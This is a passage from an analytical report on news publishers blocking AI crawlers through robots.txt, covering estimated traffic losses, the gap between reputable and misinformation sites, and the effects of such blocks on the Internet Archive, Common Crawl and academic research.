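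The SimilarWeb figure could include some bots, so part of that fall might be a drop in bot visits. The Comscore panel contains only people, and its estimate is almost as large, but its interval includes zero. That estimate also depends on the method, shrinking to about 2% in a variant that weights the comparison sites to resemble the blocking sites more closely and returning to about 6% in a simpler variant. A short-term loss of total visits is fairly well supported, while a loss of human readers is plausible but unproven.

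The estimates stay negative over a longer period but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Traffic may have recovered, or the data may have become too noisy to tell.

There is no clear effect for smaller publishers. When Zhao and Berman extended the study to the 500 largest news sites, they estimated a fall of about 3% for those ranked 51st to 100th and a rise of nearly 2% for the rest, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The interval for the lowest-ranked group runs from a 9% loss to a 14% gain, so a small newspaper can learn very little from it about its own risk.

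### Whether blocking caused the fall

A publisher might block AI bots because its traffic is already falling, so the fall would have caused the block. Zhao and Berman found no sign of this. Blocking and non-blocking sites had similar trends in the weeks before a block, and a recent drop in traffic didn't make a site more likely to block. When the researchers reran the analysis with randomly chosen blocking dates, they found no comparable fall. They also checked whether sites had changed other rules at the same time. In 19 of the 24 cases, the only changes to robots.txt concerned AI bots, and none of the other five changed the rules for major search engines.

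These checks make a coincidence less likely, but the explanation for the fall is still weak. Zhao and Berman think that AI systems mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. They consider lost clicks from AI answers a smaller factor, because AI services sent news sites few visitors before May 2024. But blocking a training crawler can't change an existing model, so the effect should appear months later, when the developer releases a new model, not within six weeks. Blocking a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User could work faster, but it would affect only people then using a chatbot to look up news.

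The comparison group is also small. It shrank as more sites blocked bots, and by early 2024 much of the comparison depended on the six sites that never did. One big story that drew readers to a few of those sites could have shifted the result.

### What the estimate means for Dow Jones and Reuters

SimilarWeb estimated that the Journal's site had 940 million visits in 2023, or about 18 million a week. A 7% fall would mean roughly 1.3 million fewer visits a week for the Journal and nearly 900,000 fewer for MarketWatch, which had 650 million visits that year.

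The same percentage drop in visits would probably hurt MarketWatch more than the Journal, because MarketWatch's free articles depend on advertising, while Journal subscribers pay the same however often they visit. Blocking could still lose the Journal some future subscribers who would have discovered it through an AI answer, or gain it some who can't get its reporting from a chatbot. Zhao and Berman measured visits, not subscriptions, so their study can't show which effect is larger.

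Advertising brought in 16% of News Corp's revenue in 2025. If advertising revenue fell by 7% for a whole year, the group would lose about 1.1% of its total revenue, roughly as much as the OpenAI and Meta licences are estimated to add. The actual loss should be much smaller, because some of the advertising is in print and the study found no clear fall in visits after 20 weeks.

The estimate is also a poor guide to the change Dow Jones made in May 2026. Zhao and Berman studied sites that were refusing AI bots for the first time. The Journal had already disallowed the best-known ones, and its new default mainly extended the block to obscure bots while letting OpenAI's back in. If visibility in AI answers brings readers, readmitting OpenAI should have helped the Journal's traffic. The study can't test this, because Zhao and Berman stopped using a site's data once it removed its block.

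Reuters offers more recent but weaker evidence. It told Digiday in June 2026 that its traffic had not fallen since it switched to an allowlist, but this compares only Reuters's own traffic before and after the switch, with no comparison group. If visits to similar sites had risen by 5% over those weeks, level traffic at Reuters would amount to a loss of about 5%. Reuters was also one of the 24 sites in Zhao and Berman's study that had already refused some AI bots, so any loss from that may have occurred years earlier. Its statement could therefore be true even if the 7% estimate is right.

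Zhao and Berman conclude that blocking has "understated costs", but accept that a publisher may choose to give up some traffic now for a stronger position in licensing talks. Dow Jones gives a similar reason for its policy.

### Reputable news and misinformation sites

When news publishers refuse AI bots, AI developers have fewer reliable sources to draw on. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, by Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, examined whether misinformation sites refuse the bots too. The researchers looked for rules about 63 AI bots in the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable sites and 710 that regularly publish false or misleading claims. They took the list of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources for accuracy and political bias.

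Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI bot from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI bots on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one. Almost four in ten reputable sites named none, while those that named any averaged about 25.

The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed an AI bot. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because outside roughly the 10,000 most visited websites, reputable sites were still more likely to disallow AI bots than misinformation sites of similar popularity.

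This gap could increase the share of training text that comes from misinformation sites. In May 2025, about 52% of the reputable sites in the study disallowed GPTBot, compared with about 5% of the misinformation sites. The study includes 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites that have a robots.txt file. If a crawler ignores these files and visits every site, misinformation sites make up 13% of the sites it visits. If it obeys the rules set for GPTBot, it can visit about 1,510 reputable sites and 470 misinformation sites, and the share rises to 24%.

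That calculation counts sites rather than articles, and a developer can filter out sources it considers unreliable. It also treats robots.txt as the only barrier. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested for server-level blocks by requesting each site's homepage first under a neutral name and then under two names associated with Anthropic's bots. They counted a site as blocking a bot if it answered the request under the neutral name but refused the one under that bot's name.

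| Name sent with the request | Reputable sites that refused it | Misinformation sites that refused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Both names | 16.9% | 9.8% |

For ClaudeBot, the difference between misinformation sites and reputable sites disappears. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to AI bots than their robots.txt files suggest. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names at the server also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with 230 of the 486 reputable sites that refused both at the server. Some owners of misinformation sites may block ClaudeBot without having thought about it, because they use a bot protection service, but the study didn't examine the reasons. The test covered only homepages and couldn't detect sites that recognise bots by address or behaviour.

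Blocking's effect on AI answers is less certain than its effect on access. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether bots obeyed the rules, and they couldn't see which sites developers had trained on. Developers can also use reputable reporting that they copied earlier, license or hold in a search index.

Answers written from live searches are more vulnerable to blocking, because the AI system has to find another source when it can't open the best one, as Perplexity did in Cloudflare's test. If that source is another reputable newspaper, the reader loses little. The risk is greatest for local stories that only one newsroom has covered, and for AI developers without a search index or the money for licences.

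### News sites and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is the nonprofit digital library that runs the Wayback Machine. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found that 382 news sites, 342 of them local, disallowed at least one bot associated with the Archive in May 2026. Many of the local sites belong to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States, including USA Today Co., McClatchy and Advance Local.

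In January, Deck and Tameez had counted 241 such sites. Some of the increase may come from a wider search, because for the second count they added bot names to their list and checked more files by hand.

Publishers worry that AI companies could take from the Internet Archive what they can no longer take from the news sites. The Guardian limited the Archive's access after finding in its logs that the Archive crawled its site frequently, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Robert Hahn, the newspaper's head of business affairs and licensing, worried most about the Archive's programming interface, which lets software request material in bulk. He said AI companies want structured databases, and the interface "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into". He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", as quoted in Pixel Envy's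 *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. Publishers would have trouble detecting such scraping, though, because the requests would go to the Internet Archive's servers, not their own.

Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied that it limits bulk downloading and works with companies such as Cloudflare to monitor bots. He added that the Archive's terms permit only scholarship and research. The technical limits are more useful than the terms, because a company that ignores a newspaper's robots.txt is unlikely to respect the Archive's terms either. If the limits work, they address Hahn's main concern without a block on the Archive's crawler.

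A news site that blocks the Internet Archive's bot leaves a growing gap in the archive. According to Known Agents' *What is archive.org_bot?*, disallowing the bot prevents future copies of a site but doesn't remove existing ones. If the publisher later closes or deletes its old pages, nobody can fill the gap. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering part of New York State with little local news, relies on archived stories from outlets that have since closed. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, told Deck and Tameez that workarounds may exist for now, but that the loss weakens the historical record in the long run.

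Fortune (2026) notes the value of archive copies held by someone other than the publisher. If a publisher quietly rewrites a story, its own archive may contain only the new version. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair on preservation but less so on the commercial risk, because nobody could quickly copy a library's bound newspapers in bulk.

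### How a default disallow affects the Archive

News Corp sites had rules about archives before the new default. When MarketWatch, the New York Post and The Sun's American site first disallowed AI bots, they also added entries for what Zhao and Berman call archival crawlers, including ia_archiver. But Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use that name. If the ia_archiver entries were meant to keep the Wayback Machine out, they probably failed.

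A default disallow leaves no such gap. It covers archive.org_bot, the name the Archive does use, even if nobody at Dow Jones has thought about archives. Whether the Journal's approved list includes the bot is still unreported. Adding it takes two lines, as in this example from Archive-It, the Archive's service for institutions that build their own collections:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow:
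```

The empty "Disallow" closes nothing, so the Archive's bot may read the whole site.

Admitting the Internet Archive's bot would do The Wall Street Journal little harm if its paywall also keeps the full articles from the Archive. The headlines and opening paragraphs would still record what the Journal published and how it presented the news. The decision is harder for MarketWatch's free articles, because the Archive would get the full text.

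The Internet Archive might copy some disallowed pages anyway. In an older blog post, it wrote that it had stopped consulting robots.txt for American government and military sites and was looking to do the same more widely. Deck and Tameez say only that the local publishers are "at least attempting" to limit its access.

### Researchers and small crawlers

Common Crawl is in a more difficult position than the Internet Archive because AI developers are known to train on its copies of the web. In May 2025, 48% of the reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn's study disallowed its crawler, CCBot, almost as many as disallowed GPTBot. A publisher that blocks GPTBot has good reason to block CCBot too, since OpenAI or anyone else could otherwise train on Common Crawl's copy. But blocking CCBot also keeps the articles from people who use the collection for other purposes. Michael Nelson, a computer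 scientist at Old Dominion University, told Nieman Lab that the Internet Archive and Common Crawl were "collateral damage", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

Research on the news business also depends on this kind of access. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files to show how refusals had spread since 2023, and Zhao and Berman used the Archive to count the pages that publishers had put online. For their current data, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues ran a bot under its own name, with an email address for complaints. Under a default disallow, a research bot like theirs isn't allowed to open even a site's homepage. The European copyright exception for research organisations doesn't add their bots to publishers' lists of approved bots.

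A large AI company can negotiate with News Corp and pay for access. A university group or a new search engine usually can't, and may have to ask each publisher separately. A researcher studying 1,000 leading English-language publishers would currently need permission from about 20 of them. If disallowing bots by default became as common as disallowing AI bots is among reputable news sites, that number would rise to about 600. A scraper that poses as a reader could avoid asking for permission.
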